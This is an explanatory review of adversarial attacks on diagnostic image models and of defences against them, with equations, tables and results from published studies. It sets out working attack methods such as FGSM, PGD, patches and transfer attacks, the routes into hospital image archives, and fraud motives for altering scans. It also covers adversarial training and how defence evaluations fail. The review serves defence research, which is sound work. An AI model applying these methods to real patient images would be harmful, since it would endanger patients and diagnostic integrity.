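# Adversarial training and explainability methods as defences for diagnostic image models: what the evidence shows about their limits

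## How small changes to a medical image can change a model's diagnosis

A diagnostic image model is a neural network that takes a medical image, such as an X-ray, a scan, a photograph of the retina or a slide of tissue, and returns a finding or a probability of disease. The network receives the image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. It combines these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of adjustable values called parameters, and produces a score for each possible finding, such as 0.97 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 0.03 for no finding. To train the network, developers run images with a known diagnosis through it, compute its error with a formula called the loss, and change every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They commonly start with a network already trained to classify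 everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and continue its training on medical images.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered on purpose, usually invisibly, so that the model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) includes a photograph of a harmless mole that a model classed as benign with more than 99% confidence. After a change to the pixels too small for a person to see, the same model classed the mole as malignant with 100% confidence. The change looks like random noise, but the researchers stress that it would almost never arise by chance.

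Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node tissue. As a control, they shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps the amount of change but destroys its pattern. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). On retinal photographs, the attack cut the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled noise left it at 0.85. The attack cut the AUC from 0.75 to 0.55 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.56 on tissue. The shuffled noise did no measurable harm on either.

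### How an attacker finds the change

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual definition. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model and $\delta$ the perturbation, meaning the grid of changes that the attacker adds. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

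$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change a pixel. With a budget of 4/255, no pixel changes by more than 4 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Some papers state budgets on other scales, which makes them easy to misread. Bortsova and colleagues used 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 2.5/255; on a scale from 0 to 1, it would be about 5/255. At the budget they used, they found the change almost imperceptible on retinal and tissue images but faintly visible on chest X-rays. The paper's first authors judged visibility by comparing a sample of images side by side, with a computed similarity score as a second check.

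The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each of these values to plus or minus one, so the attack brightens or darkens every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$. The attack changes the image to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed, whereas training uses the same calculus to lower the loss by changing the parameters instead of the images.

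One explanation for why such a small step matters is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. Dong and colleagues trace this explanation to Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$, the step raises the loss by roughly $\epsilon\,(|g_1|+|g_2|+\dots+|g_n|)$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the sum has 150,528 terms, none of them negative. With random noise of the same size, the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

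Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard stronger attack, repeats the step many times at a smaller size:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t};\theta),y))\big).$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget. The gradient changes as the image changes, so recomputing it at each step finds errors that a single step misses. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, compared the two methods on a melanoma model that classified 87.6% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 1/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 30%, and PGD with 20 steps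 reduced it to below 0.5%.

### What the attacker knows, wants and can reach

Any claim that an attack or defence works depends on a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change and what they want. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one. The two are the same for a model that only decides between disease and no disease.

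In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. The attacker need not be an insider at the manufacturer. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, point out that a hospital's model usually comes inside a commercial product, which an attacker could buy and take apart. An attacker without the parameters can instead mount a transfer attack by training a substitute model on similar data, building the adversarial example on the substitute, and using it on the real model. This is less certain to succeed than a white-box attack.

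Recent success rates for transfer attacks are high but hard to interpret. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven architectures, with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Iterative white-box attacks succeeded at least 97.7% of the time, and single-substitute transfer attacks about 81%. However, the models had been trained only on ImageNet, not on the medical tasks. The success rate counted every image that a model misclassified after the change, so it may include images the model would have misclassified anyway. The averages also include attacks at 32/255, where the changes are plainly visible.

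The attacker must also get hold of the image before the model processes it. Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network that joins the scanners, the radiologists' workstations and a central database. Levy and colleagues describe three ways into it: over the internet, through the institution's Wi-Fi, and by physical access to the equipment. Depending on the point of entry, an intruder may be able to alter the output of one scanner, all new scans, the scans that one doctor handles, or the whole archive. Researchers have demonstrated both a remote breach and the planting of a device on site. Some archives can be read without a breach. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. To change a diagnosis, an attacker who can read these files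 must still put an altered copy where the model will pick it up.

### The experiments that brought the question into medicine

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its approval of the first image-reading algorithm that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. In a preprint from the same month, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) examined what an attacker could do to such systems. They built three models patterned on well-known published ones. One used retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, one used chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, and one used magnified photographs of the skin to detect melanoma. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on public medical data.

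They attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 0.02$. They also tried adversarial patches, which are visible, computed patterns that cover part of an image and work on any image, in any position. As a control, they pasted in a patch made from an ordinary image that the model scored most strongly for the wrong class. The table gives accuracy, with AUC in brackets.

| Input | Retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
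|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Patch, transfer | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

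An AUC of zero means that every diseased image scored below every healthy one, which is far worse than guessing. The models' average confidence under white-box PGD was 100%, so a user who distrusted only low-confidence outputs would have had no warning. The transfer results somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve. The substitute had the same architecture as its target, and Bortsova and colleagues note that medical studies of transfer before theirs had also trained both models on the same data. When they trained the substitute on different data, the attacks became much less effective.

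Most of the preprint's argument concerns motive. Doctors earn more by doing more under fee-for-service medicine, and Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years after more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. To stop such fraud, an insurer might require a model to confirm each lesion before paying for surgery. A dishonest doctor could then alter the images, and could choose borderline cases in which no human reviewer would be sure of the right answer. A company running a drug trial could likewise alter scans used to measure tumours, and an insurer could alter mildly positive retinal photographs to avoid paying for operations. All of them already handle the images, so they would not need to break into an archive.

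The *Science* article compared these scenarios with existing practices in American medical billing, especially upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. It put medical fraud at $250 billion. There was therefore a real incentive for such attacks, but the article reported that none had yet been discovered in health care.

### Why medical images may be easier to attack than photographs

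Ma and colleagues attacked models for the same three diseases and found that strong attacks succeeded on nearly every image with a budget below 1/255. They wrote that attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255. The comparison is loose because the figure for photographs refers to targeted attacks, and forcing a model to give one chosen answer out of ImageNet's thousand classes is harder than flipping a yes-or-no diagnosis.

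Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared the two kinds of image on more equal terms. They trained the same six networks on two-class tasks from seven radiology datasets and four standard datasets of non-medical images, with training sets of equal size, and attacked all of them with FGSM. The radiology models typically suffered more. As a possible reason the paper proposes label sharpness, which measures how alike two images can be and still have different labels:

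$$\hat{K} = \max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\|x_j-x_k\|}.$$

The numerator is 1 when images $j$ and $k$ have different labels and 0 otherwise, and the denominator is the distance between the two images. Label sharpness is therefore high when two images with different labels are very close together. A breast scan with a small tumour may differ from a healthy one in a few pixels, whereas a picture of a cat differs from one of a lorry across the whole image. Label sharpness was about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for the medical datasets and $1\times10^{-4}$ for the others.

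Across the datasets, the damage from attack increased with label sharpness. At an attack budget of 2/255, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the network, and for every network it was weaker at 8/255 than at 1/255. These results moderately support a link between label sharpness and vulnerability to attack, but with eleven datasets, any other property that separates radiology from everyday images could produce much the same pattern. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge a similar limit in their related finding on ordinary test error, where they could not establish that label sharpness was the cause.

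Ma and colleagues had offered two other explanations. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, which spreads the model's sensitivity over a large part of the picture. Their evidence was a handful of examples, and they conceded that some photographs are just as intricate. They gave more weight to the second explanation, that networks designed for ImageNet are too large for simple medical tasks, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image. They plotted the loss around sample images and found it much steeper for medical ones. But they inferred the cause from the plots and did not train smaller networks to see whether the loss became less steep.

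Finlayson and colleagues noted that the field relies on a few standard pre-trained networks, which should help transfer attacks, where an attacker builds the altered image on a substitute model and uses it against the target. Bortsova and colleagues tested this with targets and substitutes that shared an architecture. When both models were pre-trained on ImageNet, the attack lowered the AUC on retinal photographs from 0.94 to 0.00; when both started from random parameters, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Chest X-rays showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The effect reversed on tissue images, where pre-training had not improved diagnosis. Shared pre-training therefore seems to matter where developers have most reason to use it. Finlayson and colleagues also argued that standardised positioning and exposure make attacks easier, since the perturbation need not survive changes of angle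 or light, but they did not test this.

### Two proposed defences

Much of the research on protecting these models has focused on making them harder to fool or on detecting altered images before anyone relies on the output. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by generating adversarial examples against it as it learns and training it to label them correctly. This amounts to minimising the loss on the worst image an attacker could find within the budget. Explainability methods can help detect altered images. An attribution method scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the model's output, and a saliency map displays those scores, usually as a heat map over the image. A detector, which is a separate test that flags attacked inputs, can use the scores, or a clinician can look at the map and judge whether the highlighted region is relevant to the disease. This approach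 has some initial plausibility because Ma and colleagues found that attacks on medical images moved the highlighted area away from the lesion and onto parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis.

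## Adversarial training: what the model is made to learn

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this target with the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)\Big].$$

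In the inner maximum, the attacker takes the model's parameters $\theta$ as fixed and finds the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over all images and their labels. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses the parameters that make the average as low as possible. If a developer could bring it close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation would fool the model, because even the worst one would leave the loss low.

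### One training step

The inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute quickly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran one of their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. A single training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
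2. Run PGD on each image for seven steps of 2/255, keeping the parameters fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original, correct labels.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next batch meets attacks computed against the updated parameters, so the attacks keep pace with the model.

Changing the parameters in step 4 also changes which perturbation is worst, so it is not obvious that the step makes progress on the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem shows that it does if the loss is smooth and the worst image is found exactly, because the direction that lowers the loss at that image then also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, since common networks have kinks in their loss and PGD finds only an approximately worst image. The case for the method therefore rests partly on experiments, in which the loss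 on attacked training images fell steadily.

The attack used in training has to be strong enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM at a large budget, the network fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they could learn to classify unaltered images. Even for the large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

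### A worked example with a linear model

A model simple enough to solve by hand shows where that trade-off comes from. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding the results, and a positive score means disease. The margin is how far the score falls on the correct side of zero. For such a model, a single FGSM step is the worst possible attack, and it reduces the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

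Now take a chest X-ray from a patient with the disease. The model uses a thousand weak features, each a single pixel with a weight of size 0.01, which together contribute 0.12 to the margin. It also uses one strong feature with a weight of 1, which contributes 0.3. This could be the mean brightness of a region where the disease shows up as a white patch. Changing every pixel in the region by $\epsilon$ changes the mean by no more than $\epsilon$. With a budget of 4/255, or about 0.0157, the sums are:

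| Features used | Margin on the unaltered image | Most the attacker can remove | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand weak | 0.12 | 0.157 | −0.037 |
| One strong | 0.30 | 0.016 | 0.284 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.173 | 0.247 |

A model that relied on the weak features alone would give the wrong diagnosis after the attack.

Ordinary training optimises the margin in the first column, which is highest when the model uses all the features, whereas adversarial training optimises the one in the last column, which is higher with the strong feature alone. Each unit of weight on the weak features adds 0.012 to the margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.0157, so any weight on them lowers the worst-case margin. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.3 and lets the attacker subtract the same amount. If the budget were 2/255, the attacker could subtract only 0.0078 per unit, and adversarial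 training would keep the weak features too. The budget therefore partly determines what evidence the model uses.

*Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analysed linear models with more parameters than data and found that adversarial training acts as a penalty on the weights. Two standard statistical methods, LASSO and ridge regression, are special cases. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which also determines how much damage an attack can do, and tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

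The discarded features carried information. A second patient might have a white patch so faint that the strong feature contributes −0.05, while the weak features still contribute 0.12. The model with all the features scores 0.07 and detects the disease. The adversarially trained model misses it, even though nobody has attacked the image.

### Robust and nonrobust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this distinction a general form. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number, and write the two possible labels as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

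$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A useful nonrobust feature meets the first condition but not the second. If the X-ray above is typical, the attack reduces each weak feature's average agreement with the diagnosis from 0.012 to about −0.004, so the feature indicates the wrong diagnosis. The strong feature's agreement only drops from 0.3 to 0.284.

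Nobody can list the features in a deep network like this, so Ilyas and colleagues looked for them indirectly. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and wrongly labelled. The main pattern that matched the new labels was the one the attack had added. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

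Some of that success could have come from traces of visible features that happened to match the new labels. In a second version, the researchers always relabelled images of a given class as the same other class, so that relying on visible features would give wrong answers on the test. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, which is good evidence that patterns invisible to people can carry real information about the class.

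Medical images also contain useful nonrobust features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label experiment with a budget of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. Their networks reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and Mouton and colleagues leave open whether the same holds at higher resolution.

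Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a case in which adversarial examples do not exploit a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of model weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful nonrobust features are, arguing that truly useful features should also be enough for a network to learn good general representations of images.

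Researchers also dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If the same is true of medical images, adversarial training may discard fine detail that a radiologist would consider relevant, along with meaningless artefacts. That would make the loss of accuracy harder to accept.

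### Setting the balance between accuracy and robustness

The min-max objective counts only attacked images. Developers who want to protect clean accuracy can include the unaltered images as well. The simplest way, one of several that Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared, adds the loss on the clean image to a weighted loss on the attacked one. A widely used alternative is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced:

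$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,f(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^{*})\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the model's output on the clean image with its output on the attacked image $x+\delta^{*}$. The attack in TRADES searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, whatever the label. Because the KL term needs no label, developers can also compute it on images that no expert has diagnosed.

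The two terms correspond to two ways of failing. A model can be wrong on an attacked image because it was already wrong on the original, or because the original was on the correct side of the decision boundary but within the attacker's reach of it. The first term reduces the first kind of error, and the second pushes the boundary away from the images. The number $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the weight of the second term. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. Their results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack, show the effect of raising it:

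| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by about another 5.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which no setting could avoid the trade-off. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label switches every $\epsilon$ along it. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can change its answer on every one. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only adversarial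 training finds it. So theory alone cannot determine how much accuracy a model must lose on a given diagnostic task.

### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Part of the loss may come from how networks process a mixture of clean and attacked images. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the mean of the values computed for a batch of images, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. In use, it relies on averages stored during training. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that clean and attacked images have clearly different averages, so a single set of stored values suits neither kind well.

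Dual batch normalisation uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images and shares all other parameters. Xie and Yuille tested it on ImageNet against a 2,000-step attack that aimed for a specific wrong class and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range. A network with one set of layers, trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, had a robust accuracy of 20.9%. With two sets, robust accuracy rose to 38.3% when the network used the layers for attacked images. When it used the layers for clean images, its clean accuracy was 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary model.

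Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, applied the method to X-rays, CT and MRI. In each training step, they attacked the images using ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255). They then passed the clean and attacked batches through separate layers, added the two losses and updated the shared parameters. The resulting models did not differ significantly in AUC from ordinary ones.

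When the model is in use, nobody knows in advance whether an image has been altered, so it is difficult to choose between the two sets of layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* that the clean layers give good clean accuracy but reduce robustness, and the adversarial layers do the reverse. Han and colleagues' analysis fits this, as they link the network's preserved complexity to the clean layers and its robustness to the adversarial layers. A reader should therefore check that a paper's clean accuracy and robust accuracy come from the same set. If they don't, they describe two models, and a hospital would have to choose one for each image. Choosing automatically would require a detector for altered images.

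Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used the same dual-normalisation design to raise accuracy on clean images rather than resistance to attack, and gained 0.7 points on ImageNet with a large network. High clean accuracy in a model with this design is therefore not evidence that it resists attack.

Other designs avoid the choice. Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation, and their network reached 74.06% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 23.56% under PGD attack, compared with 59.28% and 13.57% for adversarial training with ordinary batch normalisation. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) keeps two sets of layers during training but uses only one afterwards, for both clean and attacked images.

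### Robust overfitting and the cost of training

In ordinary deep learning, long training rarely does harm, and error on new images usually keeps falling. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training can increase error on attacked test images, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, this error fell to 43.2% soon after the first planned reduction in the size of the parameter updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Robust overfitting also affected TRADES.

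Stopping training early was the best remedy Rice and colleagues found. Penalties on the weights and common ways of varying the training images did no better on their own. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues reached 43.2% error under attack, about the same as the 43.4% that TRADES had reported. Much of the apparent progress of newer methods may therefore have come from when their developers stopped training. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point on the test images themselves, which makes their reported errors slightly too low. Mouton and colleagues used a separate set of attacked images, which is sounder.

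Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with ten steps an update takes about eleven pairs of passes instead of one. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at more than tenfold in typical cases, though they cite faster algorithms. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes that the dual-normalisation method of Xie, Tan and colleagues also adds significantly to the computation, and that shortening its training to compensate severely reduced its performance. Larger networks need still more computation, and Xie and Yuille found that robustness kept improving up to a network of 638 layers, far beyond the point where extra depth improves ordinary accuracy much. Once trained, however, the model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

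### What the method promises

Adversarial training gives a model measured resistance to the attacks tried, within one perturbation budget, but doesn't prove that the model resists other attacks or larger perturbations. For the linear model, the worst perturbation is known exactly, so the margins in the first table are guarantees. For a deep network, PGD may miss a worse perturbation, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most the measured figure. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

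To look for worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated worse perturbations could exist. High accuracy under attack can be misleading if something in the model obstructs the attack's search. Resistance at one perturbation budget also doesn't guarantee resistance at a larger one. For example, their model for handwritten digits lost accuracy sharply just beyond the budget used in training.

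Certified methods aim to prove that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer for a given image, whatever attack is used. Rice and colleagues describe several families. Some check the network exactly with mathematical solvers, while others compute looser bounds that are easier to obtain, and not all of these methods scale to large networks. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift the vote only by a limited amount, so a large majority guarantees that the answer will stay the same for any change up to a calculable size. Because the method estimates the majority from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, such as 99.9%. Every diagnosis needs many runs of the model, and the model must still recognise the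 disease through the noise.

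## How a defence is tested: attackers who know about it

Few defences come with a proof of robustness, as certified methods do. Researchers test the rest by attacking the defended model and counting the images it still classifies correctly, so a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to target the model and the defence together. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set two conditions for a fair adaptive attack. The developers must specify the defence completely before the attacker starts, and only the threat model may restrict the attacker. If the developers then repair the defence, they must test the repaired version with a new adaptive attack. A defender has to show that no attack works, since a single successful one is enough to defeat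 the defence.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model appears robust because something obstructs the attack's search for adversarial examples, even though they still exist. If the gradient is missing or misleading, PGD and most other white-box attacks fail to find them.

Rounding inside a computer can be enough to cause this. Suppose a model computes one score $z$ for an image and converts it into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the correct diagnosis. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

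$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p)\,\nabla_x z .$$

With a score of 5, $1-p$ is 0.0067, which is large enough for PGD to follow the gradient. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no diagnosis, and every image that fooled the old model also fools the new one. But the score of 5 becomes 50, and $1-p$ falls to about $2\times10^{-22}$. The computer rounds $p$ to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

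Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they found three causes. Some defences include an operation without a usable derivative, such as converting each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Others change the image or the network at random, so the gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. A few pass the image through a long repeated computation that makes the gradient vanishingly small or extremely large. In principle, an attacker can get around these by replacing the operation with a smooth approximation, averaging over the random choices, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long computation.

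Athalye and colleagues tested these ideas on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and they had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero.

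The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255, in line with its developers' claims. The other took less computation to train, and its developers had claimed much less robustness for it.

### Signs that reported robustness is false

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspicious:

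- A one-step attack such as FGSM fools the model more often than PGD. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so a worse result suggests that its search has become stuck.
- A transfer attack, or another attack that does not use the model's own gradients, does better than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Someone who may change every pixel freely can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero.
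- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack found none.
- A much larger budget does not give the attacker much more success.

Thermometer encoding, which converts pixels into zeros and ones, showed the second sign. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%.

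An evaluation can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because they only detect an attack that is failing at its aim, not one whose aim is badly chosen. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a defence that used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. It gave little reason to suspect gradient masking, and its developers had tested it with an adaptive attack. However, their attack tried to fool every detector except the one for the correct class, when only the detector for the predicted class affected the outcome. An attack with a better-chosen aim reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% when the detectors were set to reject 5% of clean images.

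### Why adaptive testing did not settle the matter

The detector ensemble was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues selected from recent machine-learning conferences. They report that developers tried adaptive attacks on almost no new defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Many developers had reused an attack that defeated some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The team's successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, and no single attack would have worked on every defence.

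Several developers combined a new component with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either alone. The table shows three such combinations on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding. Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each network layer and sets the rest to zero, and ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image before classifying it.

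| Added to adversarial training | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% |
| K-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | about 50% | 32% |

All three were less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in the tests by Athalye and colleagues and more than 40% on the kind of network used for ME-Net. The added component probably also obstructed the search for adversarial examples during training. The model would then have trained on weak examples and failed to learn to resist strong ones, like a network trained only against FGSM. When a defence "includes adversarial training", readers need to know which attack the developers used in training and with what budget.

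### AutoAttack and what it leaves out

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning for each new defence. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, which causes the rounding problem described above. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn. The first two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best image found so far. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's outputs without gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it directly. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

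AutoAttack's developers ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence but did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

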